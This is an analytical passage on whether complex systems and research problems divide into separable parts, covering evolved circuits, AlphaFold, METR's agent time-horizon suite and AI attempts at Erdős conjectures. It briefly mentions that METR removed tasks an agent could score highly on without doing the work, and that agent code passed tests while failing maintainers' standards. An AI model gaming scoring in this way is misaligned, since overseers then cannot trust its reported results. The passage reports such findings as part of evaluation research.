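This is why White would test whether the parts of a biochemical pathway follow the same laws inside it as they do in isolation, rather than whether the pathway is nearly decomposable. Suppose an enzyme in a test tube runs at half speed when the sugar concentration is 1 unit. If another molecule in the cell binds to the enzyme and lowers the concentration needed for half speed to 0.1 units, the enzyme will run at 91% of full speed at 1 unit, and a model of the pathway based on the test-tube result will be wrong. But a biochemist who suspects such an influence can add the other molecule to the test tube. Sensitivity to context makes decomposition more laborious, but prevents it only when there are too many influences to test.

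Wimsatt developed a related idea, interactional complexity, for Levins's third kind of system, beginning with his dissertation and *Complexity and Organization* (1974). Biologists can divide an organism by its anatomy, cell types, genes or chemical reactions. In a piece of granite, divisions by properties such as density and chemical composition mostly follow the same boundaries, but in a fruit fly the boundaries differ. An organism is interactionally complex when parts from one division also affect parts from another, so no single division includes all the causal interactions.

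Wimsatt gives an example from heredity. Suppose two genes are on different chromosomes. Half the animals in a population carry only version A of the first gene and version B of the second, and the rest carry only versions a and b. The problem is to predict what share of the eggs and sperm made by the next generation will carry both A and B.

- If we treat genes as the units, half of all copies are A and half are B, so we would predict 25%. Treating chromosomes as the units gives the same answer, because different chromosomes sort independently.
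- If the animals mate at random, the answer is 37.5%. A quarter of the offspring have two AB parents and make only AB eggs or sperm. Half have one parent of each type, and a quarter of their eggs or sperm are AB. To predict this, we have to treat whole eggs and sperm as the units, because A and B arrived together in one of them.
- If the animals mate only with their own kind, the answer is 50%, and we need to know about mating pairs to predict it.

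Each unit leaves out a cause that a larger one includes, although geneticists need the smaller units for other questions. But the example doesn't show that the population has no parts, because under random mating the genes soon come close to linkage equilibrium, and the error from treating them as separate becomes negligible. Wimsatt also points out that the cell's machinery for shuffling chromosomes is a complicated adaptation that makes genes look more independent. Evolution produced much of the separability that geneticists rely on here.

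### A circuit that nobody designed

Electronic circuits provide a clearer test because investigators can disable any part and observe the effect. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can rewire by loading new settings. He wanted the circuit to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

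He used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 grid of cells, where 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it was connected to its neighbors. There was no clock and there were no outside components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds, so many people thought the task was impossible. The procedure was simple:

1. A computer generated 50 random settings and loaded each one onto the real chip.
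2. It played ten half-second tones and scored how far the average output for one tone differed from the average for the other.
3. High-scoring settings contributed more to the next 50, with some recombination and a few random changes.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible errors. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

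Thompson then tested which cells mattered by holding some at constant values and checking whether the circuit still worked. He could do this to 68 of the 100 at once. Some of the other 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant, in one case much less well. He suspected that they influenced their neighbors through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. An investigator who analyzed only the wiring diagram would have concluded that these cells had no effect.

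The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range of the experiment, but its output began to flicker when the chip was much hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded the best settings onto another area of the same chip, their score fell by about 7%. But another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. Nominally identical chips can differ noticeably. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, ran the same simple oscillator on four chips of one modern model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6%.

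Thompson and a colleague later worked out part of how the circuit functions. They divided it into three sections and found that all three are inactive while the input voltage is high. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input voltage dropping, the output reflects how long the input had been high. They could not find where the circuit keeps this information. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behavior.

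Thompson's evolved circuit is good evidence that a system can do a difficult job without separable parts, and that selection can find such a system fairly quickly, but it is weak evidence about nature. Thompson found the lack of modules unsurprising because nothing in his procedure favored them. In organisms, several pressures may favor them. A living thing also has to work at varying temperatures, and its offspring have to build the same design again from slightly different materials. Natural selection should therefore select against a design that depends on the peculiarities of one piece of material. Thompson hoped to remove this dependence by testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures.

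Few circuits like Thompson's are on record, partly because researchers lost access to suitable chips. Whitley and colleagues explain that the manufacturer discontinued the chip he used, the one whose settings it had fully documented, and that manufacturers began to encrypt the settings of later chips. These experiments stopped until other researchers reverse-engineered a different chip.

### Wireless chips designed by machine learning

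Engineers have recently produced similar designs for practical use. In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues described a way to design the metal structures that guide high-frequency signals on wireless chips. An engineer normally assembles these from familiar pieces, such as coils and transmission lines, each with its own job. Karahan and colleagues instead divided the area into small squares that could each be metal or empty. They trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would transmit signals, then had a program search for patterns that met a specification. A grid of 20 by 20 squares allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns, far too many to check one by one.

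The resulting shapes look random, and amplifiers built with them worked well over a wide range of frequencies. Sengupta said that people could not really understand the structures, and that the method sometimes produces designs that don't work, so engineers still have to check them.

The rest of the chip still divides in the usual way. A metal structure connects to the transistors at only a few points, and an engineer who has measured how it responds at those points can use it without knowing why it has that shape. So the structure is a separable part of the chip, though it has no separable parts itself. Biologists may often have a part like this, which they can identify and use but cannot divide further.

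### Explanations that don't mention parts

People can still understand a system without separable parts if they can explain it in some other way. Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains such explanations. They hold that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that these explanations use neither. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, reports that Silberstein and Chemero have in mind explanations based on the overall pattern of connections in a network and how its activity changes over time. These are meant to account for mental abilities and for conditions such as schizophrenia and autism.

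A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, extends the claim to systems biology and presents a dilemma for philosophers who think biological explanation is mechanistic. They can admit that many complex systems are exceptions, or they can stop requiring localization and decomposition. The second option leaves it unclear how a mechanistic explanation differs from any other causal one.

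If this is right, such systems exist, as Simon thought, but they don't escape us as he claimed. However, an explanation can leave out parts that the system has. Burnston cites the use of network measures to explain how fast a disease spreads. In a small-world network of contacts, an infection can reach everyone in a few steps. This explanation doesn't depend on who the individuals are, but the population still consists of them, and may well be divided into weakly linked towns. To show that a system has no separable parts, someone would have to look for them with a method that could find them.

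*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) answers an earlier version of the argument. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder had compared two ways to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. One was an imaginary computer that would measure the speed, calculate the error and adjust the valve, step by step. The other was James Watt's governor, in which weighted arms swing outward as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. Van Gelder thought the governor did not divide into components with separate tasks. Bechtel replied that it does. The valve controls the steam, and the arms turn the engine's speed into an angle that can move the valve. A programmer would not have listed these tasks, but we need to know them to understand how the governor works, and equations that describe its motion don't replace that knowledge.

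Bechtel is right that the governor has parts that do different jobs, but Simon's definition also requires the parts to be weakly linked. The governor's arms and the engine strongly affect each other all the time, so the governor is a composed system but not a nearly decomposable one. An engineer also chose its parts. Equations could in principle describe Thompson's circuit too, but nobody has been able to say what job each of its 32 cells does.

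Burnston thinks both sides often assume what he calls atomism, the view that we can describe each part's function with little reference to the rest of the system. He agrees that complex systems refute atomism but thinks we can still decompose them within a context. His main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that neuroscientists usually describe as processing motion. About 94% of its cells also respond to depth, and its map of depth cuts across its map of motion, so we can't split it into a motion area and a depth area. But we can still say that MT represents motion in some circumstances and depth in others, and that its combination of functions differs from that of other visual areas. Background rhythms in the brain's electrical activity might switch a group of cells from one function to another, roughly as radio stations share the air by using different frequencies.

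This is a reasonable description of MT, but how useful the approach is depends on how many contexts matter. If an area's function depended on 20 conditions that could each be present or absent, there could be more than a million contexts to study. Burnston says investigators should look for the changes in context that alter a function and ignore the rest, which works if few changes alter it. He also allows them to add new functions whenever they explore a new context, so it is hard to say what finding would show that a brain area could not be decomposed.

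### How far computers have moved Simon's limits

Computers have improved enormously since 1962, but how much this extends Simon's limits of memory and computation depends on the problem. Wimsatt's extension of a table by Lewontin shows how many numbers are needed to predict evolution at one gene when other genes also vary. For 32 genes with two versions each, the full problem requires about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers. This falls to about 4.3 billion if eggs and sperm combine at random, to 32 if the genes are also in linkage equilibrium, and to one if their effects also simply add up.

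An IBM 7090, a large computer of 1962, could hold 32,768 numbers in its main memory. Each extra gene doubles how many numbers must be stored, so that would have been enough for at most 15 genes. A modern laptop with about 34 gigabytes of free memory could hold the 4.3 billion numbers needed for 32 genes. Memory has grown more than 100,000-fold, but we can handle only 17 more genes. The limit has risen much more for systems whose parts interact only in pairs, because a million parts have only about 500 billion pairs.

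In 2011, Kresten Lindorff-Larsen, David Shaw and colleagues used a purpose-built computer to simulate 12 small proteins atom by atom, and the proteins folded into approximately their known shapes. The longest had 80 amino acids, while a typical human protein has several hundred. In 2012, Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues simulated an entire bacterium with 525 genes. They divided the cell into 28 processes and treated them as independent for one second at a time, an application of Simon's short-run proposition. So this simulation is not an example of a computer overcoming a lack of separable parts.

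Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids was a better test. The problem does not divide well along the chain, because amino acids far apart in the sequence can touch when the protein folds. In 1996, Daniel Minor and Peter Kim showed that the same stretch of 11 amino acids formed a helix in one position in a protein and part of a flat sheet in another, so no one could have predicted its shape from the stretch alone.

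In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In that year's blind test, its median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 angstrom, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. It learned from about 170,000 known structures. It also uses related proteins from other species, because amino acids that touch tend to change together as species evolve. Nobody had to work out what each stretch of the chain does separately.

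Whether this amounts to understanding depends on what we ask. Carlos Outeiral, Charlotte Deane and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaFold 2 and seven other predictors had learned how proteins fold as well as their final shapes. The programs' intermediate steps predicted the type of folding pathway less accurately than a simple rule based on features such as chain length. In the same year, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov reported evidence that AlphaFold 2 had learned an approximate measure of a structure's energy, because it could pick the best of several candidate structures without using related proteins. Both results could be correct, since a program could recognize a stable shape without having learned how a protein reaches it.

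Predicting how a system behaves without separating it into parts gives people some of the benefits of understanding it, including the ability to act. Someone who wants a drug to fit a protein, for example, may need only the protein's predicted shape. But such a prediction usually doesn't show which cause to change or when the prediction will stop working. A researcher who wants to know why a mutation stops the protein from folding needs to know what would happen if the sequence were different, and she may not be able to learn that from even the best shape prediction.

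Learned predictors also reflect the selection effects in their training data. Most known protein structures came from crystals, and a protein has to hold a fairly steady shape to crystallize. When DeepMind applied AlphaFold 2 to nearly all human proteins in 2021, the model made confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids. Many of the rest are probably in stretches that have no fixed shape on their own. Some of these stretches take shape only when they bind to another molecule, so their structure depends on something outside the protein.

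A predictor could still help find tangled systems even if nobody can explain them. Suppose one program forecasts a system's behavior from all its variables with an error of 5%, while a set of programs that each use only one group of variables has an error of 40%. The difference would be evidence of strong links between the groups. Before concluding that none of the groupings works, an investigator would have to try many of them and give the separate programs enough data to become as accurate as they can. Unlike a failed search for parts, the successful forecast would show that the system has regular behavior to explain.

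## Whether records of divided research tasks overstate what can be divided

One way to learn whether research problems can be divided is to look at research that people have already divided. Volunteers have split long proofs into hundreds of pieces, and engineers have split a puzzle into more than a million steps and given each one to a language model. Some forecasts of AI progress assume that much more research can be divided this way. An AI agent, a program built around a language model that can use tools and work unsupervised, might manage a day of research but not a year. If someone could divide a year's work into day-long tasks, agents could do all of it. But people often choose projects like the proofs and the puzzle because they are easy to divide, so the record may overstate how well other research would divide.

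### What a finished proof leaves out

Medawar, who called research the art of the soluble, also doubted that papers show how anyone solves a problem. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), first given as a BBC radio talk in 1963, he argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of misreporting facts. A standard paper gives the methods, then the results, then a discussion, as if the author had collected facts with an open mind and only afterwards asked what they meant. Medawar thought scientists start with a guess and look for facts that bear on it, so he wanted papers to open with the discussion.

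He had no survey to support this. The BBC's listing (1964) presented the talk as a hypothesis that the case histories in the rest of the series would test. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*, describe his main concern as a formal structure that sanitizes the story and leaves authors no room to discuss their reasoning.

Mathematicians also rewrite their work once they know the answer. Simon compared a lemma that advances a proof to the click of a safe's dial when it reaches the right setting. Every lemma in a finished proof looks like a click because the author has left out the ones that led nowhere. During the search, she often couldn't tell which true lemmas would be useful. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a paper about testing AI on unsolved problems, quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that he often finds it much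 harder to discover what the crucial lemmas should say than to prove them.

Suppose a mathematician spends 78 weeks working out which five lemmas she needs, then a week proving each one. With four colleagues, she could prove all five in one week, so the project would take 79 weeks instead of 83. Someone who read only the finished proof would see five separate lemmas and might expect five people to finish in a fifth of the time.

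Some recorded divisions did guide the research. In 1986, Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about a class of equations called elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles then worked on the conjecture for about seven years, mostly alone, and announced a proof in 1993. It had a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired the next year. Ribet's division came years before the proof, so it was not just a way to present the result afterward. But it left one very large piece, and nobody found a way to divide that piece among many people.

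Rewriting can also make work look less divided than it was, as when an author merges several students' partial results into one argument. Since finished papers can either overstate or understate the division, dated notes or announcements are better evidence.

### Splitting a proof that someone has already found

Formalization projects show how far people can divide a finished proof. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets whose elements have unusually few different sums. Tao organized volunteers, who formalized the proof in about three weeks.

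Projects like this usually start with a blueprint, which lists every definition and lemma and what each depends on. A volunteer who picks a lemma can assume the statements of the earlier lemmas without knowing how anyone will prove them. If Lean accepts her proof, it will fit with the others. Each piece therefore depends on the rest only through a few fixed statements, which makes the pieces even more independent than Simon's weakly linked rooms. But the organizers could write the blueprint only because they already had the proof.

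The number of pieces in a formalization also depends on what earlier projects have formalized. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, describes the formalization of a result that an OpenAI model had found about distances between points. The proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, or about 67,000 per page. It was that long mainly because the proof cited a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain, so the formalizers had to derive it from first principles. The number of separately checkable steps therefore depends heavily on what the library contained and is very little evidence of how far people could have divided the discovery.

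People have also divided mathematics that nobody had yet solved. In 2024, Tao started a project to determine, for every pair of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, whether one implies the other. That made about 22 million yes-or-no questions. Volunteers and automatic theorem provers settled the great majority within weeks, although a few took months. But Tao chose this problem because he wanted one that a large collaboration could divide.

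### A puzzle with a million steps

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), leading language models usually succeed with up to five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate falls to zero. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with twenty disks without a mistake.

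The models fail because small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 53% chance of finishing six disks, which take 63 moves, and about one chance in 29,000 of finishing ten. MAKER has a language model choose one move per call, repeats the call several times, and accepts the first answer to lead by a set number of votes. If each vote independently has a 1% chance of being wrong and the wrong votes all agree, a wrong move has about one chance in 96 million of getting four votes ahead before the right one does. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is then about 1%. Voting wouldn't help if the model misunderstood a position the same way every time.

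This is an impressive demonstration of reliability, but the engineers had divided the task in advance. They knew it consisted of single moves and gave the model a rule for choosing each one. Each move also depends on the earlier ones only through the current position and the last move, which fit in a few lines of text. A half-finished research project is much harder to hand over, because its state includes failed approaches and hunches about what to try next.

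Researchers choose this puzzle because it has these properties. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) used it to test another system of cooperating agents, as a controlled way to check whether a system keeps reasoning correctly over long sequences. The paper also notes that an ordinary algorithm can solve the puzzle. These are good reasons to use it to test reliability. But even many experiments with the puzzle can't show how often research problems can be divided, because everyone knew beforehand that this one could be.

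### How tasks enter METR's suite

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the research nonprofit METR updates as new models appear, is probably the best-known record of how much work agents can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert takes, so an agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task much sooner.

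METR excludes work that is easy to split. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. So METR's suite is not biased toward work that divides trivially, such as the Towers of Hanoi. By METR's standard, that puzzle would be close to a one-move task done a million times, although the moves have to come in order.

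The suite favors tasks that can be separated from everything around them. METR wants each task to be self-contained and well specified, with success that a computer can judge. For Time Horizon 1.1, released in January, METR added 73 tasks that had passed its quality checks and removed 15, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). It generally removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily get a high score without doing the work. This is sensible for a test, since a confusing task measures luck as well as skill. But researchers often start with a confusing description, and much of their work is making it clear.

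METR acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks and that the choice affects the results. With the new version of the task suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one GPT-4 model's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

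In a separate note on the method's limits, one of its main developers at METR (2026) points out that every task in the suite is self-contained and none involves going back and forth with a person, while most months-long work requires collaboration. METR also mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might be able to do in a year or two, which he says could introduce selection bias.

Suppose someone used these results to forecast whether an agent could do a year of research, or about 2,000 hours of work. An agent with a 16-hour horizon could do it as 125 pieces if the project divided that way and there were a way to tell which pieces had failed. METR's results are good evidence that agents can complete many tasks of this size. But METR's staff and contributors had already separated those tasks and arranged for a computer to score them. The suite doesn't measure how hard it would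 be to do the same for a year of research, or test whether the 125 results would fit together.

### Passing the tests and fitting in

Two METR studies bear on whether the pieces fit together. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The researchers scored the model's work with the developers' tests, then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand.

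The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 attempts was ready to use. The four of these that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or inadequate documentation. Reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the average task had taken a developer. The tests checked whether the new code worked, but the code also had to follow the project's shared conventions and be easy for other people to maintain.

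This study was small, and METR calls the repair times rough and subjective. METR also notes that the tasks may be more clearly defined than most, because comparing the two kinds of scoring required tasks for which a developer had written many good tests, so the agent might have done worse on ordinary tasks. But these projects have unusually high standards, and an agent might do better where documentation matters less.

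METR (2026) reported a larger comparison. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR adjusted the models' scores for the reviewers' inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some failures were matters of style, but other changes broke code elsewhere in the same project, which is a direct sign that those pieces were not separate from the rest.

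Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems, so it does not conclude that agents can't meet maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so current ones may do better.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains in an analysis of coding benchmarks that people wrote the original tasks for each other, often during long exchanges between contributors. The description, the accepted code and the tests therefore don't always form "clean, isolated tasks", and some tests accept only one particular solution. Such a benchmark would reject correct work and make agents look worse than they are.

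Selection can also hide what AI contributes. In an earlier experiment, METR found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. When it began a new experiment in August 2025, many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this probably makes its estimate of the speedup too low, since the developers who refuse may be the ones who gain the most from AI.

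### Why the attempts have to be counted

In the odds formula, a list of successes, however long, gives only the selection ratio multiplied by the true odds. Mathematicians have run into the same difficulty with AI. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Tao observed that "successes are announced and failures are not". Nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many problems were tried.

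On August 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what it called a selection of ten results on long-standing open problems. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI had not said on how many other problems it spent $2,000 without finding a solution. At that price, ten successes would have cost $4,000 each if OpenAI tried 20 problems, and $200,000 each if it tried 1,000. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* made the same criticism and added that machines generally solve well-defined problems whose proofs may share elements with known ones.

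Scientific American reported experts' complaint that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. If so, earlier mathematicians had already done part of the work, and the problems were more divided than the announcement suggested.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, fixes its list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty when 652 of the catalog's problems were open. A model has one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the others solved none.

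Adamczewski and Bloom also made many less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, and the model settled five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It had settled one of the three missing from the official score during the official run, but they didn't count it because it cost $405 at the model's actual prices. The settled conjectures varied greatly in difficulty for the model, which settled one in all six attempts and another in only one of three.

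A report that listed only the successful attempts would include 14 solutions, which together cost about $4,600. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, so about 98% of the money went to attempts that produced no solution. The total comes to more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved, while each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. The model completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures.

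In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it had not yet made public, and this time it said roughly how many problems the model had tried. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had been working on about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. These figures don't give a success rate. Dividing 722 by 4,000 gives 18%, but this may count some results more than once, because a family can include several papers about one result. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this may leave out other problems the model solved, because OpenAI published the results that it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some of the published proofs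 may also be wrong, since not all of them have been checked by computer.

The release was still more informative than August's. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that it included statistics on the problems attempted and estimates of the computing used. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had urged companies to disclose these details and their prompts, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Without them, outsiders can't check how much of the work people did in writing the question.

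These manuscripts may provide little evidence about decomposition even if they are all correct. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them, so nobody had to divide those problems among different workers. OpenAI used a large swarm of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that it earlier claimed to have resolved. But the swarm is evidence that the problem can be divided only if the agents split it among themselves instead of each attempting all of it.

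The agents in the Erdős paper could delegate work to other agents. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier benchmark, OEIS Open, found no difference in accuracy between this arrangement and a basic agent. That result concerns one set of conjectures and a general-purpose tool, so a better method of dividing the work might still help. But the result doesn't support the idea that the successes in the Erdős paper came from splitting problems up.

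### Research questions without a test

Most benchmarks leave out research whose success no computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried to fill this gap with what they call shadow evaluations. They took two good papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but not yet published. They gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the original authors to grade the results.

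The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Writing and running the code was the part with clear goals and quick feedback. To answer the questions, the agents also had to decide which experiments were worth running and what the results meant. We would expect this pattern if research contains pieces that agents can do and other work that connects them.

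Two papers are too few to establish a pattern, and the graders may have been less receptive to answers that differed from their own. The failures also don't show that either question was indivisible. The original researchers had answered both, perhaps by splitting them into smaller questions that never appeared in the papers. But the experiment has an advantage over a list of solved problems, because Kirgis and colleagues chose the questions before they knew whether the agents would succeed, and reported what happened.

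When people help agents, a count of successes can leave out how much the people contributed. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks that would each take a person four to eight hours, and 60 succeed, 35 of them after someone steps in. A simple count would include all 60, although the agents finished only 25 without help. Some of the help might be trivial, such as granting access to a file. In other cases, a person might notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem, which is part of the work of dividing a project.

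### Weak solvers or indivisible problems

None of these failures is strong evidence that research is hard to divide, because a weak solver would fail in the same way. The Erdős list gives good reason to suspect that the solvers were weak. By September 1, Epoch AI had seen solutions to five of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), updated on October 29, lists 17 as solved, many of them by OpenAI's October release. So at least 12 of the 63 conjectures that no earlier attempt had solved, or 19%, were solved within two months. Bloom picked the conjectures for their difficulty before anyone had solved them, so this is much better evidence that success is spreading than a collection of announcements would be.

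A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't solve a conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts each. If it had a one-third chance of solving another conjecture, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, and it averaged roughly three attempts on each of the 56 it never solved. The Lean requirement may have caused more failures, because a model could find a correct argument and use up its budget before formalizing it.

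But a problem can be solved without being divided. A stronger model may solve a problem because it can consider more of it at once, just as a bigger computer can store more variables without finding any separate groups among them. Success on more problems would then show that solvers had improved, but not whether the problems could be divided. This may not matter to someone who only wants the answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who plans to get a year of research from agents that can each do a day of it.

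Existing data could provide a first test. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since the tasks are similar in length, something else makes some of them harder for the agent. Researchers could ask people who have not seen the results to rate how much each task's steps depend on one another, then check whether the agent failed more often on tasks with more interdependent steps. The raters would also have to judge how much specialized knowledge each task needs, because that could explain the same failures.

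An experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers would choose a list of problems in advance and give the same model the same total budget for each one under three conditions: the model works on the whole problem, the model divides the problem, or an expert divides it.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model succeeds with the expert's division but not with its own | The problem divides, but the model can't find the division |
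| The model solves every piece, but the pieces don't combine into an answer | The pieces affect one another more than the division allowed |
| The model fails on the pieces and on the whole | The model may be too weak, so the result says little about the problem |
| The model succeeds on the whole problem but not with either division | The problem may not divide in a way that helps this model |

Even the last result would show only that two particular divisions failed, so the researchers would need several experts and several models. It would also matter whether the expert had seen the solution before dividing the problem. Someone who has read the solution can list the right lemmas, as the organizers of a formalization project do, but an expert who hasn't would face the problem that Litt describes. If a model succeeded only with help from someone who had read the solution, we could conclude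 that the problem can be divided in hindsight, which wouldn't help much in solving it.

Shadow evaluations are well suited to this because the original authors know the answer. They could give an agent only the central question, then add the subquestions they had used one at a time. If the agent began to succeed once it had the right subquestions, it would have failed earlier because it couldn't divide the problem. If it still failed when it had all of them, the difficulty would be in solving the subquestions or combining their answers.

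Agents also leave evidence that Medawar's scientists rarely did. Epoch AI has published transcripts of some of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran. Researchers could count how many intermediate claims a model proposed, how many it proved, and how many it used in the final proof. If a model proposed 40 lemmas and used five, the finished proof would leave out 35 guesses about how to divide the problem. The count would need to include failed attempts, since a model that proved many lemmas without solving the problem may have divided it in the wrong way.
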